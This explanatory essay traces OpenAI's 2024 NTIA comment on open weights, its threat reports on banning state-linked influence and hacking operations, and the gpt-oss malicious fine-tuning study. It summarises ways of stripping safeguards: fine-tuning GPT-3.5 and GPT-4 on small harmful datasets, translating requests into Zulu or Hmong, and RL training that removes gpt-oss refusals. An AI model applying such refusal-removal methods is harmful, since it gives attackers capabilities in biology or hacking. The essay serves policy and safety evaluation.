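# OpenAI on API access, misuse detection and open weights: from the 2024 NTIA comment to gpt-oss

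## What OpenAI told the US government about open weights in March 2024

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells online access to its strongest language models and keeps the models on servers it controls. In March 2024 it told a US government inquiry that this arrangement had let it find and cut off state-linked hackers, and that it could not have done this if the same models had been available for download. In August 2025 it still released a capable model, gpt-oss, for download. The two acts do not strictly contradict each other, but they raise the question of how much misuse a developer can prevent by keeping a model on its own servers, and when preventing that misuse stops being a reason to withhold the model.

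### Weights, servers and control after release

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what text it produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and modify it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Under API access, the weights stay with the developer. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's answer. ChatGPT also counts as API access, since its users don't get the weights.

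A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can log what users ask, filter requests and answers, revoke an account, and patch a weakness for everybody at once. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties organisation, gave examples in its own submission to the inquiry. Microsoft adjusted its filters after users discovered that misspelt prompts made its image generator produce sexual images of Taylor Swift, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs blocked the user who had made robocalls in a synthetic Joe Biden voice (CDT, 2024).

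Neither remedy works once the weights are public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, lists the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of open models. A developer can ask a hosting site to take the files down, but copies already in circulation remain there. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the government report that came out of the inquiry, gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point at which anyone could stop it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, had already judged open release generally riskier than API access, partly because it has no "undo" function.

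In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, requested public comments on open weights. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 had asked for a public consultation and a report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or that someone could easily modify to perform, at a high level on tasks dangerous to security or public health. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) asked, among many other things, how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, how long an open model takes to match a closed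 one, and whether anybody could regain control over weights that had already spread. It also noted that the lack of monitoring might worsen existing problems such as fake intimate images and disinformation. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written responses. OpenAI's is dated 27 March, the day of the deadline.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI (2024) opened its comment with the history of GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. The company announced the model in February 2019 but declined to release it. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It chose a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions with time in between to watch for harm. The first version had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355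 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November.

In its 2024 comment, OpenAI said that it had not observed significant misuse of GPT-2 and that this had given it the confidence to publish the full weights. It was more guarded when it released the last version, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and adding that it could not be aware of all threats. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown that the model could be misused by fine-tuning it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that little occurred, because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies. OpenAI stressed this weakness of open weights later in the same comment.

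OpenAI had other reasons to release the full GPT-2 model. By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A survey by researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to go ahead. This is an early example of reasoning about marginal risk, which recurs throughout the later debate. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools.

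In June 2020 the company changed course and offered GPT-3 only through its new API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used the weights, and an API might bring the models within reach of small firms. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse. Because nobody could predict what people would do with the models, it felt "inherently safer" to keep access adjustable. In the 2024 comment OpenAI quoted the commercial and misuse reasons but left out the one about size and cost. That reason is also relevant to misuse, because if few could run a model like GPT-3, publishing its weights would not have helped an ordinary spammer much, though a government could presumably have found the hardware.

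The controls OpenAI described in 2020 also differed from those it defended in 2024, because it had largely moved from vetting customers in advance to catching abusers after they had gained access. At first it admitted only approved customers, reviewed every application before it could go live, and cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (campaigns that fake grass-roots support). It considered open-ended applications, where a user can generate large amounts of text from any prompt, especially prone to misuse. By 2024 it was offering such an application to the public for free or at a low price.

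OpenAI readily acknowledged the benefits of open weights, including academic research on how models work internally, running models locally on one's own devices, and modifying them creatively to suit one's own needs. It pointed out that it had published the weights of CLIP, which links images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It also said that companies publish weights for business reasons, such as strengthening their brand, recruiting, and attracting outside developers who might improve their technology.

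### The hackers, and an argument in four steps

OpenAI wrote in the comment that it had recently worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to assist their operations. The two companies had made the account closures public in February. OpenAI said the disruption "would not have been possible" if the weights had been widely available, because the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

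As an argument for API access this needs four things to be true.

1. The misuse passes through the developer's servers.
2. The developer can recognise it there.
3. The developer can cut it off.
4. The user whom it cuts off has no equal substitute.

OpenAI argued for the first directly, by contrasting its own servers with the hackers' hardware. It offered the episode itself as evidence that it could recognise misuse and cut it off, since it had found these groups and acted against them. One success shows that OpenAI can recognise misuse, but not how often it does, because the hackers it missed would not appear in the comment.

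OpenAI did not say in the comment what the groups did after losing their accounts, or what else they could have used. It did call GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 "at-the-time frontier models", which suggests that a hacker would have had to use something worse, and that may be right. The availability of substitutes matters because if users can download an equally good model, they can carry on after their accounts are closed, and the developer can no longer watch them. The developer would still have what it learned before the closure, which is useful but less valuable than preventing the misuse.

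Even setting substitutes aside, the hackers' ability to host the models themselves does not mean they would have done so. Running a large model takes equipment and effort that a web account does not. In its final report, NTIA discussed OpenAI's example and noted that, since these operations had relied on closed models, adversaries might continue to use closed models even when open ones are available. This is a fair point against "would not have been possible", but not a decisive one. The open models that hackers passed over in 2023 and early 2024 were weaker than GPT-4, and nobody has observed what they would have done if they could have downloaded GPT-4 itself.

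CDT also noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had themselves found only "incremental" changes in attackers' behaviour and no particularly novel AI-enabled techniques. It added that criminals already had their own tools, such as WormGPT, a model for cyberattackers derived from GPT-J, a small model with public weights. If OpenAI's service had given hackers only modest help, then banned hackers lost only that modest help, whatever other tools were available.

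### What OpenAI conceded and what it promised

OpenAI's comment described both open-weights releases and access through APIs and products as tools for achieving beneficial AI, and said that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both". It conceded that people who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, but said this difference mattered little for the time being because OpenAI did not rate even its own most capable models as especially risky. By its own assessment, then, the misuse it had been able to stop through API access involved models that posed no catastrophic danger.

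That assessment came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. Under the version then in force, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, autonomous operation, persuasion tailored to individuals, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It committed not to deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. As an example, it cited its own study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological attacks, in which it had concluded that the model added no significant marginal risk.

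OpenAI proposed that other developers also assess catastrophic risk, whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access, but only if their models cost "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" to create. Developers of cheaper models would be exempt, because an assessment could take up a substantial part of their budget and the evidence suggested that their models were much less likely to be dangerous. A cost threshold is easy to administer, but cost and size don't reliably indicate capability. The NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. CDT noted that small specialised models, such as those that design DNA, may do as much harm as large general ones.

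OpenAI set a stricter test for open releases. Because a malicious party can fine-tune an open model to enhance its harmful capabilities, OpenAI said the assessment should cover both the model as shipped and "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". OpenAI said it already did some testing of this sort, and in 2025 it applied the same standard to gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might.

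OpenAI's last and most far-reaching concession was that it expected the frontier capabilities of the day to "eventually proliferate widely", whatever any one company decided, as algorithms improved and spread and computing power became easier to get. It concluded that society must become more resilient. Its examples were giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models so that they can strengthen their defences, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and improving the detection of outbreaks. If a model proved to pose severe risks, its developer might keep it behind an API for a time and warn those who needed to prepare. OpenAI likened this to "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw withholds the details until others have had time to repair it. If so, API access gives others time to prepare, but the argument about hackers holds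 only temporarily, because a banned user who has no equal substitute this year may well have one next year.

### Two other submissions, and the government's answer

Other respondents addressed more directly how soon a substitute would arrive. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers (2024) expected that open models might fall further behind the frontier. His reasons were that training costs were heading past a billion dollars within a few years, leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, good training data was running short, and closed models were becoming cheap enough to erase open models' price advantage. If he was right, losing access to the best closed model would become a bigger setback for a hacker over time.

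Withers listed the same safeguards OpenAI had relied on: filtering harmful queries, restricting outputs, monitoring for misuse and revoking access. He wrote that all of them are generally easy to remove once people can download the weights. He also raised a danger that the hacker episode does not show. A state with a private stock of software exploits could fine-tune an open model on them, unseen by the developer, and end up with a model better at attack than any API customer could obtain. Withers granted that open weights benefit research, customisation and firms that do not want to depend on a supplier. But he thought America's adversaries stood to gain disproportionately, since they could download models that US export controls on chips might prevent them from training.

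CDT disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. It asked the government to compare open models with closed ones, with the internet and with the small models already in circulation, and found that nobody had yet made an adequate case for a substantial marginal risk. It considered the benefits of open models, including competition and independent scrutiny, well supported. For example, it reported that researchers who had uncovered covert racial bias in language models could not run all their tests on GPT-4, because OpenAI's API did not expose enough of the model's workings. OpenAI had presented the power to revoke access as a defence against hackers, but companies can also use it against critics. CDT quoted an open letter in which more than 300 researchers complained that AI companies had suspended the accounts of people evaluating their models.

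CDT also argued that the safeguards of closed models are fragile. In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own API on fewer than a hundred harmful examples and largely undid its refusals. In another, 340 examples were enough to undermine GPT-4's refusals at a rate of 95%. In a third, researchers translated forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and got past GPT-4's defences 79% of the time. These results are strong evidence against relying on a model's refusals, but weaker evidence against monitoring, because OpenAI's logs still record requests that trick a model on its servers, but not requests to a model running on a user's own computer. CDT accepted this, writing that the publisher of an open model cannot recall it or monitor its users consistently, and that the difference is "clearly relevant". It added only that closed providers would enforce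 their rules imperfectly, as social media platforms do.

So the two organisations largely agreed on what a developer gives up by publishing weights, but they disagreed about how much evidence of harm a government should have before it interferes.

On that point the NTIA sided more with CDT. NTIA (2024) published its recommendations on 30 July 2024 and advised against restricting the weights of systems available at the time. It concluded in the full report that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It proposed that the government collect evidence about the capabilities and risks of models, evaluate it against thresholds set for each kind of risk, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits, possibly by limiting the release of weights.

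The NTIA also took substitutes into account. It would count a risk as marginal only if it went beyond what closed models, other technologies and already public weights allow. It asked the government to keep measuring the "policymaking runway", its name for the time between leading closed models gaining a capability and open models matching it. Restrictions can work only within that interval, since it may be impossible to remove a capability once an open model has it. The agency acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

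## What the threat reports show about finding and stopping misuse

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which OpenAI published on 14 February, discussed the hacking groups that OpenAI mentioned to the NTIA six weeks later. OpenAI has published more threat reports since, most recently in October 2026. These reports are the main public evidence of how well a developer can find and stop misuse of a model that it keeps on its own servers.

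### Five hacking groups

OpenAI closed the accounts of five state-affiliated groups. Two had links to China (Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon), and one each to Iran (Crimson Sandstorm), North Korea (Emerald Sleet) and Russia (Forest Blizzard). Most of their requests were for ordinary office and programming work. Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers and looked up public information about intelligence agencies. Forest Blizzard researched satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. More suspiciously, Crimson Sandstorm asked about common ways for malware to avoid detection, and three of the groups generated text probably meant for phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

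OpenAI concluded that its models gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of public, non-AI tools, so the groups lost little when OpenAI closed their accounts. OpenAI had reasons to play down the danger of its own product, but the finding is more believable because it also weakened the company's case for API access.

OpenAI had help beyond its own logs. It credited "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft", whose threat-intelligence team published technical details on the same day. In the logs, a request to debug a script looks much the same whoever sends it. Microsoft defends its customers' email and computers, so it can follow a group's attacks for years and learn its habits. OpenAI did not say which company first recognised the groups, but a developer with the same logs and no such partner might not have found the prompts suspicious.

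### From a lead to a ban

OpenAI's investigations start with leads, some of which come from outside the company. Meta supplied the lead that exposed "No Bell", a Russian-origin campaign about African politics described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Investigators use OpenAI's own models to pursue leads and analyse how suspicious users behave. They then group accounts that behave alike into a cluster and compare what the accounts generated with what has appeared online. In another Russian-linked case, a user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts.

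OpenAI tries to work out who is behind a cluster of accounts, then bans the accounts and shares what it has learned with other companies and sometimes the authorities. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), for example, describes an Iranian campaign that produced articles and comments about US and British elections. Microsoft had already reported some of the campaign's websites. OpenAI found and banned its ChatGPT accounts, and Meta then used OpenAI's information to confirm that an Instagram account was connected to Iran. In May 2024, OpenAI said that its own AI tools had allowed it to complete investigations in days that would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

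Operators can make it harder to match published text to model output. In one Iranian case, OpenAI found that the operator had rephrased articles before publishing them, possibly to avoid detection. OpenAI had to use its models to compare the meaning of the two versions. Other operators removed the em-dashes that readers associate with AI writing, in one case leaving a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian news site.

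OpenAI's "Silver Lining Playbook" case, from February 2026, shows how much attribution depends on inference. Users of a small set of ChatGPT accounts drafted English emails in the name of a Hong Kong firm, Nimbus Hub Consulting, inviting state-level US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. They worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs (virtual private networks), which hide a user's location. OpenAI judged that the accounts likely originated in China and that the operators were on the mainland. The second conclusion must depend mostly on the choice of characters, because Hong Kong and Beijing share a time zone.

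OpenAI inferred the purpose from the pattern of the requests. The users wanted each email to present the firm as an authority, flatter the recipient by citing their public-sector career, and promise bonuses while staying vague about the work. Each email also had to describe the work as relaxing and confidential and move the conversation quickly to a video call. OpenAI thought this resembled a foreign intelligence service's approach to a possible recruit. The users also asked where federal offices were and how to install FaceFusion, a program that can swap faces in live video, and the model answered from public sources.

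OpenAI acknowledged that some of these requests could pass for ordinary recruitment or software help. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would have had little reason to refuse them, and the misuse became apparent only when somebody looked at the requests together. Nobody could have done that if the users had been running a downloaded model. But OpenAI could see only what happened on its own service, so it could not tell whether anyone sent the emails, and it found no evidence that a target had replied.

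### Thirty operations and how far they spread

Most of the later reports concern covert influence operations, campaigns to sway opinion or politics that hide who runs them. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. Between January and October of that year, OpenAI disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks, according to *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). Reports from 2025 also covered more hacking cases and fraudulent job applications, for which operators generated tailored résumés in bulk. In one of the hacking cases, OpenAI again judged that the users could work faster and write better in the local language but had not gained new offensive capability.

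OpenAI grades influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), a Category 1 operation stays within one community or platform, while a Category 6 operation triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence.

| Reported | Operation | Category | Grounds |
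|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 at most | Several platforms, no real audience |
| February 2026 | "Fish Food", Russian-linked social media content | Top of 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| February 2026 | "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low 4 | Articles on Argentine news sites |
| February 2026 | "No Bell", on African politics | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
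| June 2026 | Chinese-origin activity on US technology policy | 1 | One platform, little or no engagement |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", Iranian | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Almost 100 articles in small and medium outlets |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", Russian | 5 | A politician responded in public |

These ratings measure how far an operation spread, which may have had little to do with the AI. The six tweets that came from one prompt were part of "Fish Food". The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI reasonably concluded that the size of an account's following mattered more than the text.

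OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and nobody can count the operations it missed. It said in 2024 that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse. The users it catches may be unusually careless. Some operators posted the model's refusal messages on their own websites, and a few workers in a Cambodian scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. More careful groups would leave fewer traces, so the published cases are probably a poor guide to how the most capable attackers use the models.

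Harm is also hard to measure, because much of the evidence comes from the operators themselves. The Cambodian scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The evidence is better for another scam in the same report, which posed as a service for recovering money lost to fraud. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers had impersonated issued public warnings about it.

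### Banned users who came back

Banned users can often open new accounts. OpenAI banned the STORM-2035 operation's accounts in 2024, but in 2025 it found the operation generating tweets again, this time about Scottish independence, Irish reunification and Donald Trump. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, listed a campaign called "Stop News" under the heading "Recidivist Influence Activity".

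Country restrictions don't keep such users out either. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but in August 2026 it described a Russian group that had used VPNs to get around this. The group told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic hint that the writers were Russian. Its comments supported the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, an independent investigation by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the institute's website listed at least three current or former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute, and that much of its research appeared to be copied from elsewhere.

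These returns are evidence against the claim that a ban stops an operation. They also suggest that the operators preferred ChatGPT to their alternatives, since they went to some trouble to get back in. That is weak evidence that banned users have no equal substitute, which OpenAI's argument requires. Each return also gives OpenAI another chance to observe the operators.

### A refusal, and a campaign that went ahead

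In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, by then under way.

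The status report included a hashtag, which OpenAI then found on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons mocking Takaichi, four of them labelled as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. This is about the closest the public record comes to showing displacement, where a banned or refused user carries on with another model or with none. The operators had other ways to plan the campaign and apparently another tool to illustrate it. The campaign still achieved little. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The platforms probably did more to limit the campaign than the refusal did.

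The refusal did not stop the campaign, but OpenAI learned a great deal about it from the user's editing requests. Other status reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one, a single province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports referred to more than a hundred tactics, including mass false complaints against dissidents' accounts, forged US court documents and officers posing as US immigration officials. In one update, the user recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

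OpenAI could check some of the user's claims. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove many of the others. Officials writing to their superiors have reason to exaggerate, although the poor engagement figures suggest that this user did not always do so.

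According to the status reports, the teams mainly used AI models that they ran themselves, especially Chinese open-weight models. The user said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but if it is true, most of the operation's AI use was already beyond the reach of any American developer. OpenAI learned of the operation because one person preferred ChatGPT for editing. If OpenAI had closed that person's account when the model refused in mid-October, it would not have seen the status report two weeks later. Developers therefore have a reason to delay a ban if they want intelligence, even though acting sooner may prevent harm.

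### Chinese operators on an American model

Some Chinese operators still use ChatGPT, which is odd if they have their own models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two clusters of accounts that likely originated in the People's Republic of China (PRC). OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and both clusters used VPNs. The first was probably run by a private company with provincial governments as clients. It produced comments and images blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. The second criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and its users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

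The models refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a prominent Chinese dissident. When a user asked them to design a system for monitoring public opinion online, they gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. They did write the comments about electricity prices, which expressed views similar to those many Americans sincerely hold.

OpenAI called the choice of an American model ironic and said it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice". The two groups confirmed the NTIA's guess that adversaries might keep using closed models. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, or the staff found it convenient. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, doubted that China would use OpenAI if it "were really serious" about influencing the debate, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked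 US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. If he is right, the operations that the developer of a closed model misses are more important than the ones it sees.

The press was sceptical for another reason. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* stressed that the campaigns had achieved practically nothing. OpenAI had said the same, but argued that the case mattered because it showed which messages Chinese operators were testing. OpenAI was not a neutral observer. It depends on data centres, and accounts connected to the second campaign had spread false claims of a ChatGPT data breach.

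### "Dark Clark"

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which covered "Dark Clark", the first operation it had rated Category 5. The operators worked from Russia through VPNs and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by these employees, not AI text.

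The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima from a false address of the regional education authority. They said the emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one event took place, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring professed Bandera supporters from entering the country. OpenAI based the Category 5 rating on this response.

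The widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found relied little on its models. The operators used ChatGPT for some forged leaks and audio scripts, and at least some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. But the ban mainly took away a tool for writing memos, and they kept their think tank and its staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. The case was valuable because it exposed the operation. Linvill told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught".

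Linvill thought that the Iranian operation in the same report had gained more from the technology. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared, the first in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, OpenAI took more than a year to stop them. Linvill said that a few years earlier, an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. A ban therefore deprives the operators of something useful, at least until they find another model that writes as well. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that China-origin users had already tried open-weight models for a similar purpose, to get help writing phishing emails.

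## The gpt-oss release and the worst-case fine-tuning study

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. People could run them without an account that OpenAI could close. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and needs only 16 gigabytes. OpenAI had argued in 2020 that GPT-3 was too big for most people to run, but that argument hardly applied to these models. On standard reasoning tests the larger model came close to o4-mini, which OpenAI then sold through its API. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute both models.

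### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated a model's potential for harm by how often it refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests only the version the developer releases. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and "uncensored" versions of other open models were already online. OpenAI had told the NTIA in 2024 that tests of open models should account for such changes. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might, a process they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

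OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. Under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers left that out because gpt-oss was far from High capability in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

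The second question is about marginal risk, and Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. They did so because a developer can do little once the weights are out. Being unable to recall a model seems to make its absolute risk more important too, but nobody can recall the existing open models either, so an attacker who already has an equally dangerous one gains little from another.

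### The assumed attacker

The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one considerably further. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. OpenAI stated its assumptions, and it was generous to the attacker in one respect, because it used its own tools for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that score well.

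The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it still answered general science questions about as well as before. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version on specialist material and taught it to search the web as it worked. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player must exploit a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not release either version.

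The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by bypassing the public version's refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss weaker than o3 would presumably be below High too.

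### Biology

OpenAI ran four internal biology tests. The table shows how the fine-tuned model compared with experts, o3 and the open models.

| Test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the expert consensus (80%) | About one point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
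| Long questions about biological threats | Above experts (about 20%) | Lower | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) | Lower | Clearly higher |

The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After fine-tuning removed the refusals, it did better than the experts. Some of the improvement came from extra biological skill.

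Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss beat o3 on only one test, by one point. In the model card, OpenAI ranked o3 first on that test, and Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model and warned that their numbers were not exactly comparable with the card's. By any of these figures, the two models were about equal on the test.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

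OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological data. In principle, this safeguard is harder to undo than refusals, because an attacker has to put the missing knowledge back. But the researchers found no substantial difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had not had the same data reduction. They suggested that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the data, though they did not test this.

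### Hacking, and what 367 attempts mean

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The score on professional-level exercises kept out of the training set rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. In the model card, OpenAI put the fine-tuned model three percentage points below o3. The researchers also used five simulated computer networks, in which a model has to find weaknesses and chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues reported some success with hints, but OpenAI wrote in the model card that no model had solved any of the networks even with hints.

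The researchers had a plausible explanation for the small gains. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals didn't improve its results. Web browsing also helped little, since the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse 74% of the time and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up too soon. This is reassuring about an attacker who only has more hacking exercises to train on, but less so about later models, since developers are trying to fix these same weaknesses for ordinary users.

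An attacker can also make up for a lack of skill by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not independent. Wallace and colleagues replaced *k* with *k*^α to allow for this correlation. They fitted the curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. They called this estimate naive, and it depends on the curve still holding at several hundred attempts.

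Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the target. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code can copy the code to a private machine and fail hundreds of times without anybody noticing, but failed attempts to break into a company's live network may trigger alarms or lock accounts. The researchers thought that needing so many attempts would probably deter attackers who had to stay unseen on live systems, but might be feasible for well-resourced attackers working in private. Open weights make private attacks easier to hide, since hundreds of failed exploits sent through an API would at least appear in the developer's logs.

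### Does a small marginal risk justify release?

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. They described the net new harm from release as "limited" in the revised abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference.

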